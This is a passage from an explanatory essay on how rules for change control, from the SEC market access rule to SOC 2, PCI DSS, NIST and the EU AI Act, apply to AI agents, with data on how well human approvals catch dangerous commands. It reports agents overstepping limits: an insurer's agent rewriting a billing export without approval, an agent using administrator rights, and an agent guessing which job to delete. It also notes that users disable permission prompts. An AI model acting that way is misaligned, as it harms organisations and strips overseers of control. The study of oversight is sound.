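When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million.

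People had chances to stop it. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, and Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

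The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the episode. Such a check is ordinary change control, the kind the insurer applies to a new column. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no automatic limit to contain the damage after the installation went wrong. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the 2010 rule.

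### Limits in place of approvals

Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, does not require anyone to approve individual orders. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, fall outside set limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The controls must also block trading in securities that the broker or customer may not trade.

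These checks must happen before an order reaches the market. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker cannot comply by sending a bad order and then cancelling it quickly. The checks can be manual for an order that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and executes by hand, but they must be automatic if any electronic system is involved in executing the order.

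The decisions people still make under the rule are about the limits. The broker chooses each limit and should be able to show why it is appropriate. After a limit has blocked an order, the broker may raise the limit but must record the reason. The broker reviews the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies it. The broker must also keep direct control of the financial limits, so a customer's trading software cannot adjust its own limits.

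This is a useful precedent for agents because a regulator accepts millions of actions that nobody approved individually, provided that software enforces limits on them. Approving the trading software does not replace those limits. Knight had been using its order-routing program for years, and that did not excuse the missing limits.

The precedent works less well for some kinds of action. Every stock order has a price and a quantity, so a broker can add up its exposure and compare the total with a limit. Payments can be totaled in a similar way, but code changes cannot. A limit of ten edited files per day would not distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a rewritten billing export. Even for payments, a limit on the amount is not enough. Kruger, in *When Your Employee Is the AI*, describes an agent that is allowed to make supplier payments below a certain threshold and pays a supplier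 on the US sanctions list. The payment is within the limit but may still be illegal. A separate check against the list would catch it, much as the market access rule requires a check for restricted securities, but somebody has to think of each such check beforehand.

### Large programs also surprise their owners

Knight's order-routing program was conventional automation, and nobody at Knight knew what it would do on 1 August. This weakens the argument that people understand the programs they approve. Many organisations also run large programs whose authors left long ago and which no current employee has read in full. The path count does not support the argument either. A program with 60 independent yes/no branches has 2⁶⁰ paths, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, roughly 75 times as many as the agent with 12 tools.

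A reviewer can use a program's code to make claims about every route through it without tracing each one. If the program contains no command that deletes records, and calls nothing else that could, no route deletes one. Knight could also have found both of its faults beforehand. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have shown that moving the counter had broken it, and comparing the eight servers in 2012 would have shown that one was different. No similar check would have revealed that the insurer's agent planned to rewrite the export, because the plan did not exist until the test run failed.

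Knight can ensure that Power Peg never runs again by deleting it from every server, but telling the insurer's agent to leave the billing export alone would only make another rewrite less likely.

Making an agent repeatable would not solve the approval problem, because its steps would still depend on what it read that day, and nobody would have seen those steps when they approved the agent. It would, however, help an investigator replay a failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also note that varying sequences of actions complicate compliance audits, and that the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

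An agent's permissions, however, are ordinary software, and a reviewer can reason about them like any other program. If the agent's database account cannot delete records, and no other tool lets it do so, then none of its 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences deletes one. A reviewer can therefore establish in advance mostly what an agent cannot do.

The objection is partly right. Approving a large and poorly documented program may be nearly as empty as approving an agent, and the organisation is then relying on monitoring and limits. The SEC wrote the market access rule for conventional programs, after all. Unlike with an agent, however, the organisation could fix the problem by reading and testing the program, though this might be slow and expensive.

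### Staff are unpredictable too

When the insurer hires a database administrator, it does not list everything she will do. Like an agent, she decides how to diagnose a fault after looking at it. If organisations accept this from staff, it may seem unfair to demand more from software.

Organisations have never treated hiring somebody as approval of her changes. The administrator still needs a ticket and an approval before she alters the customer table. Similarly, the market access rule's limits apply both to orders that a trader enters by hand and to orders that a computer generates. But organisations do trust staff with a great deal of everyday judgement, and that trust depends on several things, some of which also work for agents.

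**Role** carries over best from employees to agents. Kruger, an analyst at the ethics and compliance company Ethisphere, argues that an agent needs an identity, permissions and boundaries before it starts work, just as a new employee needs a job description and system access. Permissions may work better for agents, because an organisation can give one an account that reads two tables and does nothing else, and few people could do their jobs with so little access. But a person with too much access usually has a sense of what her job does not include, whereas the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner had administrator rights and used them.

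An employee applies training to situations it did not cover and remembers being corrected. Kruger points out that an agent does not attend ethics training or sign a statement that it has understood the rules. An organisation can put the rules into the agent's instructions and test whether it follows them. It can also run the agent hundreds of times on a copy of its systems before giving it real access, which it could not do with a job candidate. But good test results may not carry over to unfamiliar work. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability over 24 months had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes consistency between runs. Newer models may have done better, but an organisation should not assume that reliability improves as much as capability.

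**Sanction.** An administrator knows that she may lose her job if she deletes a table without permission. An organisation can switch an agent off or reduce its permissions to prevent further damage, but this probably does not deter an agent the way the threat of dismissal deters a person, because the agent has no salary or professional licence to lose. In practice any penalty falls on people, and Kruger warns that employees will want to know whether they could be punished for something an agent did. Sanctions can still make the person who set the agent's permissions more careful, if the organisation has named that person in advance.

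**Questioning.** After an incident, an investigator can ask the administrator what she saw and why she acted, and can compare her answers with those of her colleagues. An agent can answer the same questions fluently, but its model generates the answers after the event, so they may not describe what led to the action. The log of tool calls is better evidence of what happened, and may be more complete than a person's memory, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted.

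Staff also volunteer information, and this matters at least as much as their answers to questions. An administrator who realises she has changed the wrong table will often report it, partly because concealing it would be worse. Rahman and colleagues found that agents noticed their first mistake without a visible error to alert them in only about one run in seven. Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence.

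Scale weakens the comparison further. An administrator might make 20 changes in a day, and her colleagues have different habits and blind spots. If the insurer runs 50 copies of one agent, a misunderstanding built into its instructions can affect all 50 at once. IMDA also warns that agents act so quickly that oversight may not catch an unauthorised action before it causes harm. Safin and Balta conclude that the less opportunity people have to correct an agent's errors, the narrower its reach has to be.

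## Where existing rules call for a person

Most of the rules auditors apply to change control predate AI agents, so whether an agent's unapproved change breaks a rule depends on who must act under that rule. Some rules name only "the entity", meaning the organisation as a whole. Others refer to "authorized parties" or "individuals", and a few require a natural person, the legal term for a human being rather than a company.

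The guidance that accompanies these rules mentions people more often than the requirements do. Organisations have to meet the requirements, but departing from the guidance is not automatically a breach. The guidance explains what the drafters intended, and auditors usually give it weight.

Suppose the insurer answers to several sets of rules. Other insurers pay to use its claims platform and expect a SOC 2 report. The insurer also accepts premiums by card, has shares that trade in the US, and processes claims for a US federal agency. Its agent has added the preferred-language column and rewritten the billing export, and nobody approved either change.

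### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report gives a service provider's customers an independent accountant's opinion of its controls. The accountant judges the controls against the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Criterion CC8.1, as quoted in *Can AI Agents Change Infrastructure and Stay Compliant?* (Fee, 2026), makes "the entity" responsible for authorising, documenting, testing, approving and making changes. The criterion does not specify who authors a change, as Fee points out, or who approves it.

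Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which describe what good controls usually include. The point on approval, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, calls for a process to approve changes before implementation but does not mention a person. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says the 2022 revision of these points stressed segregation of duties, so that "no one can approve or test their own work". "No one" most naturally refers to people, though a company can apply the same rule to software accounts. The points are not binding. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022) explains that the revision left the criteria unchanged and that an organisation need not meet every point.

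A type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of the controls. For a type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period and describes the tests. For CC8.1, the accountant usually samples changes and looks for the request, test results and approval behind each one. Fee, whose company sells software for managing infrastructure changes, draws on guidance from several practitioners to list what auditors want when an agent made the change. Besides the usual evidence, they look for a separate identity for each agent, logs the agent cannot alter, and a human approver who is not the author. That last item goes beyond the wording of CC8.1.

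A provider's own promises can still make a person compulsory. CC8.1 ties changes to the entity's objectives, and AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination these include its commitments to customers. If the insurer's contracts promise that an engineer reviews every change to the claims platform, the insurer must have an engineer do so, although CC8.1 does not mention one.

The agent's two changes fail CC8.1 under any interpretation, because there was no approval. If the insurer had used software to check each change against fixed rules and record an approval, it could argue that it complied. Its accountant would then have to decide whether those checks adequately addressed the risk.

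### Payment card rules

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to organisations that handle payment card data. Requirement 6.5.1 of version 4.0.1 covers changes to all system components in production. The procedure for each change must include the reason for the change, a description of it, its security impact, testing, a way to return to a secure state, and "documented change approval by authorized parties". The requirement applies to the insurer's customer table if the table is part of the systems that handle card data or can affect the security of those systems.

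"Parties" could include a committee, a supplier or perhaps a piece of software. The guidance beside the requirement is narrower, recommending that the approvers be "individuals with the appropriate authority" who know enough to understand what the change will affect. To check compliance, an assessor traces recent changes to their documents and verifies every element of each, including the approval.

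Elsewhere in PCI DSS, the guidance to Requirement 6.4.3 allows scripts that run on a payment page in the customer's browser to be authorised by "manual or automated (e.g., workflow) processes". This supports the view that software can authorise some things. But the guidance to 6.5.1 has no such sentence, and one could reasonably argue that the drafters would have included one if they had wanted to allow automated authorisation there.

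Requirement 5.3.5 is stricter. It bars users from disabling or altering anti-malware software unless management authorises it case by case and for a limited time. An agent that maintains servers therefore could not switch the software off under a standing permission, however carefully the organisation wrote it.

The rule on code review, 6.2.3.1, explicitly refers to people, but it applies only when an organisation reviews its own software manually. Individuals other than the code's author must then review each change, and management must approve it before release. Under PCI DSS, management can be anyone who is formally accountable for releases and is neither the author nor the reviewer. Code that a person wrote therefore requires at least three people, while the wording seems to require only two for the export that the insurer's agent rewrote, because the agent takes the author's place. An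 engineer who gave the agent detailed instructions might also count as an author, so it is safer to choose someone else as the reviewer.

PCI DSS also permits automated code review. An organisation that relies on it entirely does not have to follow 6.2.3.1, but it still has to obtain approval under 6.5.1. Whether an AI model is independent enough to review an agent's code is a question about separating roles.

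Some clauses hardly make sense for an agent. Requirement 6.2.2 calls for yearly security training for "software development personnel", and assessors check the training records and interview staff. An agent that writes most of a company's payment code has no training record. Training the engineers who supervise it probably satisfies the wording, but the clause was meant to ensure that whoever writes the code understands security.

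The PCI Security Standards Council has also published principles for using AI in payment systems, including agents. They are guidance and do not amend PCI DSS, but they make it harder to argue that an agent can be an "authorized party". The Council reasons that an AI system cannot accept responsibility, so it should not have a role that requires formally accepting it, such as giving "management-level authorization or approvals". An AI system may create, test and deploy software, but the Council advises against automating the whole chain without a person in it. It also wants one person to be responsible for what the system does.

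However, the Council does not expect a person to approve every action. An AI system may provide input to an approval decision and may act once a responsible person has made it. The Council's example is an AI system that works out which patches a network needs and installs them. A person could give anything from "a blanket-level approval" to a specific approval for each system, depending on the risk analysis. The Council also accepts that during an attack an AI system might isolate a machine or slow network traffic before anyone approves it. It warns that an attacker could exploit this power to shut down a service.

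A blanket approval for patches resembles a pre-approved change, because the supplier has already written the patch and the organisation can define in advance which machines may receive it. That reasoning is hard to extend to an agent that may alter any table in the insurer's database. Even for patches, the insurer would need to show the assessor which approval covered each change and that the change was within the approval's terms.

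### Financial reporting controls

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of listed companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting. At larger companies, an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on that control. The Act does not specify who must approve a software change. But accounts depend on software, so auditors examine "IT general controls", which govern who can change programs, who can access the data and how the systems run.

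For the insurer, the rewritten export probably matters more than the column. A customer's preferred language has no effect on the accounts, but an export that drops some policies could understate revenue. To test the controls over program changes, an auditor would typically get a list of production changes from the system itself, choose a sample, and look for the request, test results and approval for each change. The auditor would also check that the people who write programs cannot release them. AS 2201, the PCAOB standard for this work, ranks repeating a control as stronger evidence than inspecting documents, and inspecting documents as stronger than asking staff.

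AS 2201 assumes a person in one important requirement, that auditors determine whether "the person performing the control" has the authority and competence to perform it effectively. The standard also covers automated controls, which it generally treats as lower risk if the IT general controls around them work. An auditor who has established that an automated control works may rely on that result in later years if the program has not changed.

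An agent that approves changes does not fit well into AS 2201 as either a person performing a control or an automated control. It is not a person whose competence an auditor can assess from experience and answers. It also differs from the automated controls the standard describes, because its decisions may vary even when nobody has altered it. An auditor could test the agent extensively, but AS 2201 does not specify how many consistent results would be enough.

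A control can also fail when a person performs it. *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026), by Chaudhry and Saxena, who work for an accounting consultancy, gives an illustrative scenario in which an agent manages a company's financial close. The agent sends a difficult calculation, the write-down in value of an acquired business, to a junior accountant, who accepts the AI-generated figure even though it is $8 million too low. The records would show a human review, but the control would fail the AS 2201 test because the reviewer was not competent to perform it.

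Management usually assesses its controls against a framework from COSO, a joint committee of five accounting and finance bodies. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework's 17 principles, unchanged, to generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include agents. It advises organisations to treat the output of these systems as claims that need validation, and to match the amount of human checking to the risk.

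One of COSO's examples is an agent that reconciles accounts. It posts an entry automatically if the match's confidence score exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. It sends everything else to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then check a sample of the entries posted under the new one. People therefore approve the limit that the software applies, much as under the market access rule for stockbrokers. But the arrangement depends on whether the confidence score reflects how likely a match is to be correct, so testing the threshold matters at least as much as approving it.

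COSO also distinguishes between relying on an AI system as evidence and merely using it for help, though the approver's signature could look the same in both cases. If an agent matches entries to documents and a manager approves them after looking only at its output, the company is relying on the agent and has to keep records such as the model version, its configuration and the reasons for the sample it checked. If the manager repeats the matching herself, for all the entries or a sample, and documents her review, COSO does not treat this as reliance, and less evidence may be enough.

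COSO calls for documented approvals of changes to AI systems themselves, and for independent validation that may be "human or automated". It does not extend this to every change an agent makes elsewhere, and it expressly leaves ordinary change management to existing rules. The guidance therefore offers little help in deciding who should have approved the insurer's export.

Auditors may soon press companies on these points. Chaudhry and Saxena report that the PCAOB's 2026 inspection priorities include how auditors evaluate clients' use of AI, including the general controls over AI systems and the evidence behind AI-generated outputs.

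### NIST's control catalogue

US federal agencies choose security controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, and contractors that run systems for them often have to do the same. Three of its controls apply directly to changes.

CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control. It must then review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it after considering security and privacy, and keep a record. The control does not explicitly require a person to approve changes, but it does require oversight by a designated body that "convenes", which suggests a committee. Optional enhancements allow software to notify approvers, block changes until they are approved, and carry out approved changes.

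Being free to decide which types of change to control helps organizations that use agents. The federal agency and the insurer could agree that some changes, such as rebuilding a search index, do not need individual approval, and let an agent rebuild the index whenever searches slow down. They would need a defensible reason for each exclusion, and excluding "all changes made by the agent" would defeat the purpose of the control.

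CM-5 requires restrictions on who or what can access a system to change it. The control itself does not specify an actor, but NIST's discussion of it refers to qualified and authorised "individuals". An optional enhancement requires dual authorisation for selected changes, and NIST expects two qualified individuals to provide it. An ordinary software account with narrow permissions fits the main control, but two agents approving each other's changes would not fit the enhancement as NIST explains it.

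AC-5, on separation of duties, requires the organisation to identify the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and set access rights to support that separation. Read literally, this covers only people, so it does not forbid an agent from requesting, testing and releasing the same change. A rule that names a person can therefore leave a gap where the drafters wanted protection. An assessor would probably reject that reading, because the control exists to stop anyone from abusing combined powers, but the wording would still be better if it covered software accounts.

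Assessors gather evidence for these controls by examining records, interviewing staff and testing the mechanisms. For CM-3, they would look at change records and the oversight body's minutes. For CM-5 and AC-5, they would look at lists of roles and access rights. They might also try to make a change from an account that should not have permission to make it.

The NIST project mentioned earlier is adapting the catalogue to AI systems through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. On 20 October 2026, it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The project page, updated that day, listed no draft overlays for single agents or groups of agents. Until NIST publishes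 those overlays, an organisation has to interpret controls such as AC-5 itself and persuade its assessor to accept the interpretation.

### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system. A companion article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

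For most systems, Article 14 does not require these people to approve each output. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person who monitors a system and can intervene in time may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, which is an especially sensitive use. At least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

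Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Fee reported in July that EU legislators had approved a delay in June but that it had not yet been officially published. The new date for systems in the high-risk areas listed in the Act is 2 December 2027.

Fee argues that a coding agent that edits infrastructure files is not high-risk. That seems right for the agent, but the system it edits may be high-risk. The listed high-risk areas include pricing for life and health insurance. If an insurer's agent tidied the screen of such a pricing system and removed the button that lets staff override a price, the system could breach Article 14. When the insurer assesses the impact of changes to high-risk systems, it should therefore check that the oversight features still work.

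The EU's proposed Annex 22, part of its rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines, goes further and excludes some systems from critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The European Commission opened a consultation on the draft in July 2025. For critical applications, the draft allows only models that do not learn during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in these applications. They may use them in less critical work, but qualified staff remain responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

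Under that draft, a language-model agent could not decide whether a batch of tablets is fit for release, even with a person approving each step. It might be allowed to draft a training document for a person to check. A consultation draft is not binding, and the exclusion could still change, so a manufacturer should confirm the status and wording of Annex 22 before designing a system around it.

### The dispute over neutral wording

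Practitioners disagree about whether the older rules already cover agents. Fee thinks SOC 2 does. He argues that a change that goes from a prompt to production with no ticket, tests or rollback plan conflicts with CC8.1 "whether a person or a model typed it". In his view, agents did not create this failure, but they make it easier to commit on a large scale. Chaudhry and Saxena similarly see a need to extend existing controls for financial reporting, but not to create a separate framework.

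There are good arguments for keeping the rules neutral about technology. Auditors already know how to trace a change to its request, tests and approval, and they can do so without deciding whether a product is an agent. Organisations have also released software through automated pipelines for years under the same rules. A standard that described particular technologies would go out of date as they changed, and a company could escape a special rule for agents by calling its agent something else. The PCI Council's principles state that its change management requirements apply equally to AI systems, which supports the neutral view on this point.

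The opposing view is that the wording is neutral only because the drafters took for granted that a person would decide. Venuto (2026), in *Agentic AI (0)*, argues that the main compliance frameworks assume that a person decides and technology carries out the decision. With an agent, the technology does both. If the agent approves a transaction, it is unclear whether the decision belongs to the employee who set it up, the developer who built the workflow or the company that trained the model. Venuto thinks the frameworks need another layer of interpretation, though he does not consider them obsolete.

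Revilla, who founded the payments software project jPOS, argues in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era* that PCI DSS defines access in terms of human users and service accounts, which are the accounts that programs use. An agent is neither a human user nor a conventional service account, because it can start actions across several systems and an attacker can manipulate it through the messages it reads. Revilla wants a person to confirm every action that modifies production data. This is stricter than the Council's principles, which he does not discuss and which would permit blanket approval in some cases.

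The neutral reading is convincing on who may write or carry out a change. None of the change control requirements above reserves those jobs for people, although NIST's guidance is sometimes written as if people do them. The requirements leave a gap on approval, because an organisation could configure software to record an approval for every change, and an auditor's sample would then show none missing. CC8.1 does not specify what an approver must understand, but PCI DSS guidance calls for enough knowledge to understand the change's impact, and AS 2201 calls for authority and competence.

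Software might meet a requirement for competence if an organisation tested it thoroughly on the kind of change it was to approve. A requirement for responsibility is harder to meet, because sanctions and questioning work less well on software than on staff. The PCI Council treats AI systems as unable to accept responsibility, however capable they are. If that is right, better models will not meet the requirement either, and the organisation has to name a person who answers for the approval even when software does most of the checking.

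| Rule | Actor named | Usual evidence | Reading the text supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | "The entity" | Request, tests and approval for a sample of changes | Technology-neutral |
| PCI DSS 6.5.1 | "Authorized parties"; the guidance refers to individuals | Recent changes traced to their documents | Neutral on who makes the change; the guidance assumes a human approver |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | Individuals and management | Review records and interviews | People required, but only where review is manual |
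| Sarbanes-Oxley IT general controls, under AS 2201 | "The person performing the control", unless the control is automated | Sampled changes, access rights, repeated controls | Gap, because an agent as approver fits neither category well |
| NIST CM-3 | The organisation and a body that convenes | Change records, minutes and interviews | Mostly neutral; the oversight body suggests people |
| NIST CM-5 | None; the discussion refers to individuals | Access lists, settings and logs | Neutral, except for the optional dual authorisation |
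| NIST AC-5 | "Individuals" | Documented duties and access rights | Gap, because the wording does not reach agents |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Natural persons | Design documents, instructions and records of who oversees the system | People required, though seldom for each action |
| EU Annex 22 (2025 draft) | Qualified staff | Test records and human review of outputs | People required; no language models in critical uses |

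An organisation's own policy is often stricter than any of these rules. If the insurer's written procedure requires the database manager to approve every production change, an auditor will record each change the agent makes without her approval as an exception, even under a criterion as open as CC8.1. The insurer can rewrite the procedure to allow another form of approval, but it needs to do so before the agent starts work, because auditors test each change against the procedure in force when the change was made.

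## What a human approval at each step achieves

The insurer's simplest option is to keep its procedure and make the agent wait for the database manager's approval before every production change. Each change would then have a named approver, which would satisfy most of the rules an auditor might apply. Her approval would make the changes safer only if she has time to read the requests and notices the bad ones.

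### How many changes one person can review

Suppose the insurer runs 50 copies of the agent and each makes 12 changes a day. If the manager spends 45 seconds on each approval, the 600 changes take 7.5 hours a day, leaving her little time for other work.

The agents would also spend much of the day waiting. The manager would be busy for 94% of an eight-hour day. If requests arrive at random during those hours, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of roughly 6 to 11 minutes, depending on how much her review times vary. A task that needs 20 approvals in sequence would wait two to four hours. A request that arrived in the evening would wait until morning.

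Forty-five seconds is also too short to review many changes. The manager could probably judge the new column in that time, but for the rewritten billing export she would have to open the script and work out how the billing system uses the file.

AI agents can produce a very large volume of code to review. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using them to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, whose Claude models did the translation. The original had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 agents at a time finished the job in 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising them. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need over 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work, to read that many lines. The finished change added more than a million lines, which would take almost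 twice as long to read.

Approving each commit (a saved batch of edits) would not have helped much. The agents made 6,502 commits, about 590 a day, so Sumner would have had about 45 seconds for each in a full working day. The finished change averages about 155 added lines per commit, which would take 23 minutes to read at the same assumed speed.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and on separate AI reviewers. He also read some of the output, and when he found a recurring mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Once every test passed, he confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried some commands and merged the change. This single human decision covered a million lines of code, but it did not yet release the new version to users.

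The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, and a person reading quickly would probably have missed many of them. But few organisations have tests as thorough as Bun's, so this is weak evidence about what would happen to a billing system with hardly any tests.

A reviewer who sees only single actions can also miss conflicts between agents. About two minutes into the project's main run, the agents began to disrupt one another's work because several of them ran commands that set aside or discarded edits in a shared folder. Each command is routine, so an approver would have had to know what the other agents were doing in that folder to refuse one.

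The insurer could hire more reviewers, but each would then see only some of the requests. If an agent read the customer table and later emailed someone outside the company, different reviewers might approve the two steps.

Other companies face a milder version of the same problem. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its controls and change its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide from a Google research programme on software delivery, calls the time developers spend checking AI-written code a "verification tax". It advises that testing and change approval have to scale with the volume of code.

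### What reviewers catch

Much of the published data on the quality of approvals comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code. In its original default mode, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and the company's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

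Most requests are for harmless commands, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading. The lower approval rate for plans suggests that people object when they have something substantial to consider. But a user may reject a plan just to refine it, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

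Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved most dangerous commands even early on. Automation bias may explain some of the rest, since people tend to trust an agent whose last ten requests were harmless. Some testers may also have misunderstood the command, or not cared what happened to a practice environment. The article describes no comparison group that reviewed the same commands from a human colleague, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

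The test also cannot show how well the insurer's database manager would do. She might do better because she would be protecting systems she knows and would have to answer for the result. But many real mistakes are harder to spot than the clearly dangerous commands the testers saw. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was defending its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check. An independent trial with experienced administrators would be much better evidence.

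Even a far better reviewer would let some dangerous changes through. If one in 1,000 of the insurer's requests is dangerous, there are about 150 dangerous ones in a year of 250 working days. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them lets through about 130, and one who catches 80% still lets through about 30.

Anthropic's data from real work points the same way but is harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. "Seriously harmful" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. But users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the 6.3% figure even if they reviewed carefully. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

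### How supervision changes with experience

An Anthropic report of February 2026, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but stop the agent more often. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, citing the same report, says that new users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions.

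Watching the whole run and stepping in when something looks wrong may be a better use of attention than answering every approval request. But the figures do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments, or before any damage. Anthropic also notes that users may just have been changing a default setting that required approval for every action. People who disliked the agent's work probably stopped using it long before 750 sessions.

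Some users remove the approvals. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a request. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Engineers' settings can therefore let an agent act without the approvals that their organisation's procedure requires. An auditor should check the settings as well as the procedure, and an administrator can lock the settings centrally so that individuals cannot change them.

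In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the same habit at Cursor, another maker of coding tools, where "people stop reading carefully" after enough repeated prompts. Like Anthropic, Cursor sells an automated alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

### Outside approval before AI agents

Organisations were arguing about the value of approvals before they had agents. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), based on a survey of people who work in software, found no evidence that formal approval of significant changes by a change advisory board or a senior manager was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents whose organisations required such approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA's data supported its explanation that slow approvals lead teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

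This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way. An organisation whose releases keep failing, or whose systems are old and fragile, is likely to add approvals. The figure of 2.6 needs particular care because DORA's measure of performance includes speed, and waiting for a committee slows a team down whether or not the committee catches anything.

The study also does not show that review by a second person is useless. DORA agreed that no one person should control a change from start to finish, and its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, recommends review by a colleague, supported by automated tests and with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and that when every change goes through the same process, reviewers cannot concentrate on the few that need close attention. A database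 manager with 600 requests a day would face both problems.

*Implementing technology change*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that 1.6% of the changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for major changes, which often go to a board, and 1.5% for emergency changes, which often get full approval only afterwards. Major changes are more complex, so their higher rate does not mean that boards cause failures. The FCA suggested that firms may take more care in an emergency. That would be consistent with attention mattering more than the formal process, but the figures cannot prove it.

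DORA's later surveys cover AI-assisted work. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% drop in software delivery stability (TechTarget, 2025). In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams that used more AI delivered more software, but their releases were still less stable (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). Harvey and DeBellis argue that more changes lead to instability where testing and other controls are weak.

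These surveys cover AI use in general, not agents specifically, and they do not test whether more human approvals would have prevented the failures. InfoQ (2026) describes a sample calculation from DORA's 2026 guide in which a team's change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after it adopts AI. That increase is a budgeting assumption, but it illustrates how a small rise in the failure rate matters more when the number of changes grows. If the team also went from 100 changes a month to 200, its monthly failures would rise from 5 to 12.

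### The case for keeping approvals

Approvals are most valuable for rare actions that nobody can undo. In an example adapted from Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared group of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. This was a guess, and the job might have belonged to somebody else. An approval request that named the job would have let the user check it first.

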